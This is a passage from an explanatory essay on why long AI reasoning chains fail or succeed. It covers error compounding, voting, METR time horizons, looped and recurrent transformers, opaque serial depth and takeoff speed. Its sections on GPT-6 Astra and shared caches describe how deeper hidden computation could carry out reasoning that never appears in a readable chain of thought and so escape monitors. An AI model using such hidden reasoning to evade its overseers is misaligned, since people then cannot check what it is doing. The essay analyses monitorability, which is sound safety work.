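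The formula clearly fails when applied to single tokens. With an error rate of 0.1% per token, a chain of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 attempts, yet reasoning models often reach correct answers after chains of that length. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend noticeably on distant context. If only 9% of the chain's tokens, or 900, could ruin the answer, the chance of success would rise to 41%. That chance would still fall exponentially with length unless the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the chain. They propose that it does, but acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their model together.

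### Repair and voting

Repair can make the length of a chain almost irrelevant. Suppose a model that is on the right track goes wrong with probability 1% at each step, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability 20%. If s is the chance of being right now, the chance after the next step is

0.99s + 0.2(1 − s).

The share of chains that are correct settles at 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, where as many chains go wrong as recover at each step. It reaches that level within about 20 steps and stays there however long the chains run.

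In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved a bound of the same form but drew the opposite conclusion. If a model errs with probability ε and recovers with probability at most c, its long-run accuracy is at most c/(c + ε). They assumed c was tiny because they had in mind a wrong intermediate value that happens to lead to the right result. A model that checks its work may have a much larger c.

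Long-run accuracy then depends on how often the model notices its errors. If it recovers 1% of the time, accuracy falls to 50%, and at 0.1% it falls to 9%. A model that rechecks its work may also replace correct steps with wrong ones. If this raises the error rate from 1% to 5%, accuracy drops from 95% to 80%, even though the model still recovers 20% of the time. Some errors can't be undone even if the model notices them, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

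Voting can lower the error rate at each step. If three separate runs compute each step and the majority answer goes into the chain, the majority can be wrong only if at least two runs err. With an error rate of 1% per run, the probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The chain can then run for about 2,300 steps, instead of 69, before its chance of success falls to half. With five runs per step, it can run for about 70,000.

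These gains require the runs to make different mistakes. Suppose one step in 200 is so hard that every run makes the same mistake on it, and the runs make independent errors on 0.5% of the other steps. The overall error rate is still about 1%, but three votes now extend the halfway point only from 69 steps to about 136. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, and paragraphs of legal advice are much harder to compare than moves in a board game.

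### Why a model might not recover

A commenter in the forum debate gave a deeper version of LeCun's argument, which explains why c might be small. When a model learns only by imitating human text, that text rarely includes the model's own kind of mistake followed by a correction. While writing about a chess game, for example, the model may wrongly state that a player captured the queen. Chess books don't contain such mistakes, so the model continues as if the statement were true and drifts further from anything it has learned to handle. The commenter thought fixing this would take a collection of model errors and corrections many times larger than the internet.

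Another participant, whom Arbuzov and colleagues identify as Gwern Branwen, replied that models already go back and correct wrong answers they have written down. The chance of error can therefore fall as a chain gets longer, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow. Reinforcement learning also makes the enormous collection unnecessary, because the model makes its own mistakes during training and earns a reward when it recovers from them.

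### Long but simple tasks

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes between failing to learn a plan and failing to carry it out, and compounding errors can explain only the second. Early experiments didn't separate these failures. In 2023 Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problem sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones, even when trained on written-out working.

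Dziri and colleagues then checked the models' working line by line. Correct calculations on wrong inputs were usually more common than new mistakes, as you would expect if errors compound. But 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications followed working that contained an error. Those models evidently didn't depend on their working the way reasoning models do.

Two years later a team at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles, including the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that the models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, although they had plenty of context window left. With ten disks, the first wrong move usually came within about the first 100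 of the 1,023 moves required.

A steady error rate can produce what looks like a sudden collapse, so a collapse alone doesn't show that the models had reached the limit of their understanding. If a model gets 1% of moves wrong, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi perfectly is 53% with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and close to zero with ten, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

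*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that a problem with a long solution isn't necessarily hard. In preliminary tests, the same kinds of model wrote a short program that correctly solves the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves. The models could supply the method, and an ordinary computer could run it without errors. Compounding therefore matters mainly for steps that a model can't delegate to a program, such as deciding which approach to try.

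### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by the 15th turn even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of the runs.

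The error rate also rose as the task went on, even though the researchers didn't count a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn as a new mistake. To find out why, they rewrote the record of earlier turns. When it contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong totals the researchers inserted, the worse the models did. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones, perhaps because it has learned to continue a text in a way that matches what came before. Larger models were no less prone to this.

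This finding is worse for long chains than LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant error rate. But the effect disappeared in the reasoning versions of Qwen3, which were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for correct answers rather than likely continuations. They also don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they start each turn afresh. Deleting the record of earlier turns helped ordinary models too, while asking them to check their answers helped only partly. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the mistake is in the current chain of thought, which a reasoning model does see.

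The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn while still being right at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't manage more than six. Reasoning models did far better. The last column gives the error rate that would produce each result if it were constant:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate |
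|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These were all leading models in 2025, and they would probably have scored similarly on single additions. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the additions need not happen in sequence, so the task measures reliability over many steps more than serial depth.

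### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't do extended reasoning. Each call to the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. No call saw the rest of the history, so self-conditioning couldn't arise.

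For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and the wrong ones all agree, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p at 99.9%, close to the model's measured accuracy, a small lead is enough:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect run |
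|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The researchers required a lead of three, and the system made no errors. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the total computation for n moves is proportional to n log n.

The system has to vote after each small step. If each call produced 10,000 moves and the system voted on the whole batch, a completely correct batch would be so rare that the run would cost more than 10,000 times as much. This may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting on finished answers.

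Meyerson and colleagues checked whether errors were independent by running the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, and no move went wrong both times. But during the full run, one move needed 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were a sign of confusion and were wrong about 10% of the time. Without this filter, the first two votes on a move were both wrong far more often than chance would predict.

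### Steps that a model always gets wrong

The Towers of Hanoi suits voting because no move is much harder than the others. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time and kept giving the same wrong answer, so taking more votes only makes that answer more likely to win.

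Their remedy is to look ahead. If several answers for the next move disagree, the model works out the next eight moves from the current position and from the one before it. A bad move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. The system then votes on the results. These are the success rates for two models, both at a low reasoning setting:

| Model and pieces per side | Moves | One move at a time | With voting | With lookahead |
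|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini, 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 failed every time at 15 pieces and almost never at 16, although the second puzzle is longer. The number of moves mattered less than whether the puzzle contained one that the model consistently got wrong. Different models had trouble with different moves, so a mixture of models might do better than many copies of one. Lookahead would miss a mistake that the model makes every time, because the system accepts a unanimous answer without looking ahead.

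Guo, Wu and Yiu argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) that long chains fail for a reason built into the transformer. Their main test reverses the permutation word problem. The model sees a starting order and a target order of up to 16 objects and must find a series of swaps between neighbours that turns the first into the second. Across twelve models, accuracy fell below 50% when the shortest solution took between 19 and 31 swaps. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% alone and 76% to 94% with a search program.

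Guo and colleagues fitted a curve to GPT-4o's results in which the error rate starts at about 2% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further step. This rise lowers the chance of success after 22 steps to 50%, from the 64% that a constant 2% error rate would give. They suggest that attention spreads more thinly as the chain grows, which makes the current order of the objects harder to retrieve.

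The evidence for a built-in ceiling is weak. It includes a failed attempt to train the ability into a single 8-billion-parameter model using 5,000 examples. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements link spread-out attention to errors but don't prove that it causes them. The puzzle also requires a search for the right swaps, so not every failure is an error in carrying out a plan. GPT-5's 2,176 additions rule out a general limit of about 30 steps, though a running total is much easier to track than the order of 16 objects.

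### A half-life for AI agents

Most work, unlike puzzles, doesn't have steps that researchers can count, so METR's time horizons measure a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure after tests of AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The length of task that agents could complete half the time was then doubling about every 207 days.

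In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) noticed that LeCun's formula fitted these results quite well if each minute of human working time counts as a step. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing per minute, and its time horizon is a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

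The half-life model predicts how much shorter tasks must be for agents to complete them more reliably. The horizon for a success rate of p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, so it is about a third as long for 80%, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Across all the AI models, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Agents were therefore less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model predicts.

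People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. About half succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half, so the half-life model predicts that about 0.4% would succeed at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. This may be because they are better at catching their mistakes. Ord also mentions that the gap could arise because the figures combine people of different abilities, with the more able ones accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

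*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) counts steps directly in 10,664 runs in which AI agents worked through tasks of increasing length. An exponential curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain length and then failed. The kind of task affected the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model.

### What repeated runs show

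By 2026 Ord had concluded instead that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, because later analyses of METR's data found that success falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate implies. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data can't support this conclusion either.

Tasks of the same length aren't equally hard. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls by 28% between very short tasks and one-hour tasks, but only by about 9% between five-hour and six-hour tasks. At five hours, the agent already fails almost all the hard tasks, so nearly all its remaining successes come from the easy ones. The decline therefore slows even though the agent isn't getting more careful.

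Zhao's solution is to look at repeated attempts at the same task. With a constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. The task length at which four attempts all succeed half the time should therefore be shorter than the usual horizon by a factor of four. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found a factor of only about 2.4. An agent that has succeeded at a task is therefore more likely to succeed again than the half-life model implies.

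In Zhao's own analysis of METR's older data, all five leading models showed this pattern. This could mean that the risk of failure rises during a task. It could also mean that human working time poorly predicts what AI finds difficult, so that an agent can nearly always do some one-hour tasks and almost never do others. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how the human times were obtained.

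Zhao also reports Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when a model attempted the same METR task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian would have expected about 60% if the attempts were independent. Random slips would produce more mixed results. Consistent failures look more like the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, so trying again will often not help.

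METR's horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. If the half-life model were exactly right, the risk of failure per hour of human work would have fallen from 50% to about 2.5%. The comparison is rough because METR had to use new and harder tasks for the later models. LeCun's formula sets no lower limit on e, and developers have kept reducing it.

High reliability remains much harder. On the half-life model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours can do tasks of almost nine hours with 80% reliability, but only tasks of about 23 minutes with 99% reliability. Ord estimated that 99% horizons would trail 50% horizons by about four years. At METR's latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, that gap would be 22 months.

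### Seventeen million lines

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpöge and Claude runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million. But the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

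Errors don't compound if a machine checks each step and the model retries until the step passes. Suppose a proof needs 100 intermediate results, and a model gets each one right half the time. Without a checker, the chance that all 100 are right is less than 1 in 10^30. With one, the model needs about 200 attempts on average to finish the proof. In general, if each of n steps succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all succeed unchecked is p^n, which falls exponentially with the length of the proof, while the average number of attempts with a checker is about n/p, which grows only in proportion to the length.

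The checker doesn't help the model find a promising route or get past a step it never gets right. It doesn't make proofs short either. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks also confirmed a version of 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original 17 million. People still have to confirm that the formal statement at the top is the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less work than reading the whole proof.

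### Fields without a checker

Most fields have nothing like Lean. Software comes closest, because tests expose many errors, though not all. A partial check makes longer chains feasible, but the chance of finishing without an uncaught error still falls exponentially with length. If a model errs on 1% of steps and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, the length at which that chance drops to 50% rises from 69 steps to 693. Catching 99% raises it to about 6,900. A second model can do the reviewing, but it may miss the same errors the first one makes.

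Kwa and colleagues read failed runs in 2025 and found that agents had become much better at adapting to their mistakes but still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information themselves. METR has since found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, too, but it can't measure performance on them as precisely.

Outside mathematics and programming, checking a conclusion often takes much longer. A clinical trial can take years to show that a theory about a disease is wrong, and the results of a business strategy or a new law may never be clear. In these fields, a model can write a million tokens of reasoning in a few hours, but it may take years to find the first mistake. Longer chains are therefore likely to bring the fastest gains in mathematics and programming, while progress in other fields depends more on how quickly people and machines can test each conclusion.

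## Whether recurrent models remove the limit in a second way

A chain of thought gets past the depth limit by passing results through written text, but one token carries only about 17 bits, far less than the vector it was computed from can hold. Recurrent models avoid this bottleneck by sending the vectors themselves through the layers again. Some run the same layers several times for each token, and others carry a vector from one token to the next.

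### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026. It runs through its 22 layers in order, then runs through them again with the same weights, for a total of 44 layer applications per token. The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer, a 2018 design.

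Looping lets Nanbeige store about half as many layer weights as an ordinary 44-layer model, but it does about as much computation and needs an equally large cache, the stored attention values that the model uses to process later tokens. Each layer receives different vectors on each loop, so each loop needs its own cache entries. When the developers made the two loops share entries, the cache halved but the model got worse.

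A second loop might help with the chains of facts that models struggled with in Greenblatt's tests, because earlier layers could then use a fact retrieved in a later one without the model writing it down. But looping doesn't give a model more facts. In experiments that Raschka describes, reusing layers improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information the model memorised.

### Carrying a vector from token to token

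Older recurrent neural networks read a text one token at a time and carry a vector forward. Coconut, a method that Meta researchers published in 2024, carries a vector forward in a transformer by feeding the last layer's vector back in as the next input, without choosing a word. The full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, feeds back the vector and the chosen word together.

In these designs, depth grows with the length of the text. A 22-layer model that feeds its top vector back 1,000 times forms a chain of 22,000 layers without writing out any intermediate results. The drawback, described in the *AI 2027* scenario, is that training loses much of its parallel efficiency.

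Some models gain little depth from carrying a vector forward. Mamba, a popular recurrent design, updates its vector by a rule simple enough for a machine to combine neighbouring steps in pairs, as it can with shuffles. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore counts Mamba models as only moderately deeper than comparable transformers.

### Which change matters to the theory

A transformer that loops its layers a fixed number of times is still in TC0. Running d layers k times has the same effect on the TC0 proof as having kd layers, and kd doesn't depend on the length of the input. For example, a 22-layer model looped twice can't compute anything that an ordinary 44-layer model couldn't.

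The complexity class changes only if the number of loops grows with the input length n. If it grows in proportion to log n, the results on logarithmic depth apply, and the model can multiply a sequence of shuffles of any length. If it grows in proportion to n, the model could also work through long sets of if-then rules, deriving in each loop everything that follows directly from the facts so far.

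Carrying vectors from token to token changes the class of problems a model can solve, because the number of steps grows with the length of the text. A simple recurrent network can multiply any number of shuffles by keeping the current row in its vector. A transformer that feeds its top vector back a polynomial number of times can solve every problem in P, because it can feed back the vector for whatever token it would otherwise have written. It can't go beyond P if its vectors have limited size and precision, because an ordinary computer could then carry out each step in polynomial time. This kind of recurrence therefore removes the single-pass limit but only reaches the class that a chain of thought already reaches, although each step can pass more information to the next than a written token can.

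For a model with 22 layers and a text of 1,000 tokens, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Longest chain of layers without written text | Problems it can solve at every input length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 22 | TC0 |
| Two loops | 44 | TC0 |
| Ten loops, plus one more each time the text doubles | 220 | More than TC0, if the standard conjectures hold |
| Top vector fed back after every token | 22,000 | Up to P |

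### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a common measure for such designs, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an intermediate step that people can read. For an ordinary transformer, the measure covers a single forward pass, because every written token counts as readable.

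Layers are a poor unit for this, since some involve more sequential steps than others. The researchers count the steps in a circuit instead. Each gate takes at most two numbers, so adding up 1,000 numbers takes ten steps. A tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output shows how the count works:

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Steps |
|---|---|---|
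| First hidden layer | Multiply, apply the activation function | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers in two rounds, apply the activation function | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers in two rounds | 3 |

The total is nine. Strictly, the measure refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds:

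| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary transformer from Google | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |
| Mixture-of-experts test model with 91 billion parameters | 4,096 |
| Recurrent network reading T tokens | Grows in proportion to T plus the number of layers |
| Transformer that feeds its vectors back T times | About T times the depth of one pass |
| Model with a permanent memory that people can't read | No fixed limit |

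A longer text adds little to an ordinary transformer's serial depth. For Gemma 3 27B, each doubling of the text's length adds only 20 steps. If the same model fed its vectors back 1,000 times, its depth would be nearly 12 million steps.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that this design makes models shallower. They compare their test model with Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many weights per token and for which the same automatic calculator gives a depth figure of 11,268. But part of the difference comes from the number of layers, which is 28 in their test model and 48 in Gemma 3 12B.

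Serial-depth figures are comparable only under the same counting rules. Redwood Research lets each gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, which reduces the depth of Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. By that count, no open-weight model that writes a chain of thought exceeds 17,000. Redwood Research also estimates that the depth of ordinary models doubles only every three to four years at the recent growth rate of training compute, whereas running a whole model twice doubles its depth immediately.

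Depth can also overstate how much reasoning a model can do. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 12,200 serial steps come from a routine that rescales 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights.

### What OpenAI said about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. The report alarmed AI safety experts because developers monitor models partly by reading their chains of thought, and a deeper forward pass can do more reasoning that never appears there. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computation graph depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

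Raschka explains that Astra is still a reasoning model that writes a chain of thought, and that any looping would add computation before each token. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) describes looped models as putting only their final answer into words, which is wrong for Astra.

Pachocki's statement gives Astra's depth only relative to GPT-4's, which OpenAI has never published. The statement could also be true if Astra has no loops and just has more ordinary layers. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four loops through a stack somewhat shallower than GPT-4's. Four loops through a stack half as deep, for example, would give twice GPT-4's depth. Redwood Research points out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could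 be two or three times as deep as they were.

The claims about Astra therefore rest on very different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement |
| It runs some of its layers in a loop | The Information's report; Raschka thinks this highly likely but finds no official confirmation |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable | Kahn's summary of replies from Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers |
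| It uses three or four loops | A forum author's guess |
| It is two or three times as deep as its predecessors | Redwood Research's inference, offered as a possibility |

Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily raise the number of loops later, perhaps with a little extra training. Pachocki's statement doesn't settle this, and the question was still open in early September. Some looped models do let users change the number of loops after training. Huginn's developers varied the number at random while training the 2025 research model, so its users can choose 8, 32 or 64. Other looped models reportedly become unpredictable when they run more loops than in training.

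People also disagree about how much depth should cause concern. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, proposed counting a model as reasoning mainly in text if it performs no more than 100,000 serial operations between readable steps. Roger estimates that a pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so a similar model could run about 250 loops within that limit. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objects that a limit on depth guarantees little unless it is very low, and that hundreds of layers is already too many. The pairing method supports Irving's point, since 100 layers could in principle multiply millions of shuffles.

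### How a shared cache could undo the bound

A limit on loops per token bounds the total depth only if results can't return to an earlier loop. In an ordinary transformer, results can't return to an earlier layer, because each layer reads earlier tokens' vectors only from the layer below. Nor can they return to an earlier loop in a looped model with a separate cache for each loop. If the loops share a cache, an early loop may be able to read what a later loop computed for a previous token.

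Suppose a model runs ten loops for each token but has cache space for only five. Loop 6 overwrites the values that loop 1 stored, so the next token's loop 1 reads values that have already been through five loops. The model builds on them for another five loops and stores the result in the same place. After 1,000 tokens, the chain of computation could be about 5,000 loops deep, although no token went through more than ten. The model would not have to write any of these results in its tokens.

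Huginn's developers described a sharing scheme of this kind and acknowledged that it makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. Pachocki did not say how Astra's cache works, or whether the stated depth applies to one token or to a whole answer, so his statement doesn't rule out such a scheme. But there is no direct evidence that Astra uses one. The scheme would also have a drawback: the model would have to finish processing each token before starting the next, so it could no longer process a whole prompt in parallel.

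### An informal test of Astra's single pass

An informal benchmark called LatentMathBench is meant to measure how many dependent steps a model can do without writing them down. Each prompt contains starting values for a few variables and a random list of updates such as "b = b - d", and the model must give one final value. The models ran with reasoning switched off and were confirmed to have used no reasoning tokens. Astra was right half the time with about four times as many updates as the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as many as GPT-4.

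The author then found that on some long but simple lists, Astra could predict the answer by statistical shortcuts without doing every step. Multiplication and division make this easier because they produce some results far more often than others. Two new versions avoided these operations, one by using only swaps and the other by using addition, subtraction and a bitwise operation. All the models scored lower, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

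Astra's lead doesn't require hidden recurrence across tokens. Small transformers that multiplied shuffles could follow nearly four times as many with each doubling of their layers. The post on Astra's architecture cites another estimate, based on open-weight models, that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without chain of thought. At that rate, doubling the layers would multiply the length by about six. The estimate is uncertain, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Better training could also explain part of Astra's lead. Still, Astra's results could be compatible with Pachocki's factor of two, which may have a larger effect than it suggests.

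### How far looping scales

Because every loop adds computation, a fair test compares a looped model with an ordinary one that uses the same resources. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares its model, Loopie, with an ordinary model that takes equally long to train. *SMELT* (2026) describes a stricter test that closely matches computation, number of weights and cache size. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a design called LOOM at nearly equal computation. The developers of the earlier models Huginn and Ouro did not control for the extra computation.

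| Model | Parameters | Loops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | About 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use | Common-sense questions stop improving after about 8 loops; word problems and programming benefit from more |
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | 4 | Matches much larger models on reasoning tests |
| Loopie | 20 billion | 2 | Overtakes an ordinary model with 30 billion parameters |
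| SMELT | Up to 54 billion | 2 | Needs 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation for the same accuracy in predicting text |
| LOOM | 0.7 billion | 5 | Does slightly better than an unlooped model |

Two loops worked best in the SMELT tests because the researchers had to narrow the layers to offset each extra loop. In a small model, looping reduced the prediction error from 1.945 to 1.926 with two loops, 1.939 with three and 1.936 with four. The advantage of two loops over none grew with the amount of training, and it was largest on computer code.

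Part of Loopie's advantage comes from using hardware more efficiently. It stores only 27 layers, compared with 48 in the ordinary model, which leaves memory for processing more text at once. By Gao and colleagues' rough measure, Loopie therefore does about 42% more computation in the same time.

More loops may become worthwhile as designs improve. The LOOM paper gives two reasons why extra loops stop helping mixture-of-experts models. Each loop adds to the vectors, which grow until training becomes unstable, and the model keeps using the same experts, so later loops add little. LOOM shrinks each addition, feeds the original input back in at the start of every loop and selects experts separately for each loop. At nearly equal computation, five loops worked best, but they raised average accuracy only from 38.8% to 39.5%. A larger LOOM model kept improving up to nine loops, from 42.4% to 47.7%,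 but it used much more computation in that comparison.

Kahn mentions studies in which looping saved 50% to 90% of computation, far more than in the SMELT tests. Even the largest SMELT run used thousands of times less computation than training a leading model takes. The tests mostly measure text prediction and short questions, which may need few serial steps. According to earlier work that *SMELT* cites, looped models predicted text worse than ordinary models given equal computation, but did disproportionately well on reasoning tasks. The matched comparisons may therefore understate how much loops help on problems that need many dependent steps.

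### What deeper passes would mean for takeoff

If running an existing model with 20 loops instead of two greatly improved it without retraining, every copy could improve as soon as the developer changed the setting. That would support the view that takeoff will be abrupt. But 20 loops through a stack of layers take about as long as writing 20 tokens with the same stack, so looping doesn't make serial thinking faster. The extra loops would therefore produce a large jump only if models now lose a lot by putting their intermediate results into words.

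The evidence on that is thin. A full-bandwidth transformer with a billion parameters wrote shorter chains of thought on mathematics problems and was at least as accurate. But the difference in length disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

The compute argument for a gradual takeoff applies to loops as well as tokens. Going from two loops to 20 would make every token take about ten times as much compute, including the easy ones, unless the model learned to stop early on those. The gains at equal compute are small so far. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the savings in the SMELT tests equal two to six weeks of that growth. Being able to increase the number of loops would also suit Zoellner's proposal for previews, unless the model first needed substantial training to use the extra loops.

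If models mainly lack the judgement to choose good ideas, as the sceptics argue, deeper passes should help little. Astra's results don't settle whether this is true. It scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its lead on a combined index of coding tests was much smaller. Raschka attributes Astra's success mainly to better training methods and data. To separate these from the effect of depth, we would need results for versions of Astra with the same training but different numbers of loops.

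## Whether longer reasoning speeds up AI research

A model that can reason at any length will cause an abrupt takeoff only if its reasoning speeds up AI development. Long reasoning must produce useful research ideas, and AI companies must be able to test them quickly. The resulting models must also be so much better at research that the next advance comes sooner than the last, even though researchers have already found the easiest ideas.

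Serial depth mainly affects the first of these conditions. Working out a better training method may take a long argument, which a chain of thought makes possible. Longer reasoning doesn't shorten a training run, although a model that reasons well may design a smaller experiment or see that no experiment is needed. The last condition depends on how much extra research a better model can do, and longer chains are only one way to improve a model.

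### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 70 go on thinking and 30 on running experiments. If an AI system does the thinking 50 times faster, the thinking takes 1.4 days, but the experiments still take 30. The whole project takes 31.4 days, so it is about 3.2 times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

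1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A factor of 50 is plausible if models write 300 times as fast as people think, as one of Zoellner's commenters estimated, but need six times as many tokens to reach the same result. The gain depends heavily on how much of the time was thinking to begin with:

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 50 times faster | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
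| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |

If thinking in the 100-day project were already 50 times faster, making it instantaneous would add almost nothing to the overall speedup. Cutting the experiments from 30 days to 15 would nearly double the speedup, to a factor of 6.1. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

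### A floor that more chips don't lower

A model writes its tokens one after another, so reasoning always takes time. At 50 tokens a second, a chain of ten million tokens takes about 56 hours. With more chips, a company can run more chains in parallel. Engineers can also split a single pass across several chips, but each layer still needs the output of the one below, and the chips need time to exchange results. Past a certain point, only faster chips, shallower models or shorter chains reduce the elapsed time.

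For a single project this minimum is short, since many training runs take much longer than 56 hours. It matters more when the experiment requires long chains of thought. In reinforcement learning, the model has to finish an attempt before the training program can score it. If each attempt takes a million tokens and training needs 1,000 updates in a row, the run takes at least 230 days at 50 tokens a second. Developers can start new attempts before the last update is ready, but the model then learns partly from an older version's attempts. Training models to reason for longer can therefore slow down research on improving them.

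### The compute-bottleneck debate

Amdahl's law assumes that thinking can't replace experiments. Epoch AI and Forethought, two research organisations, disagree about how far it can.

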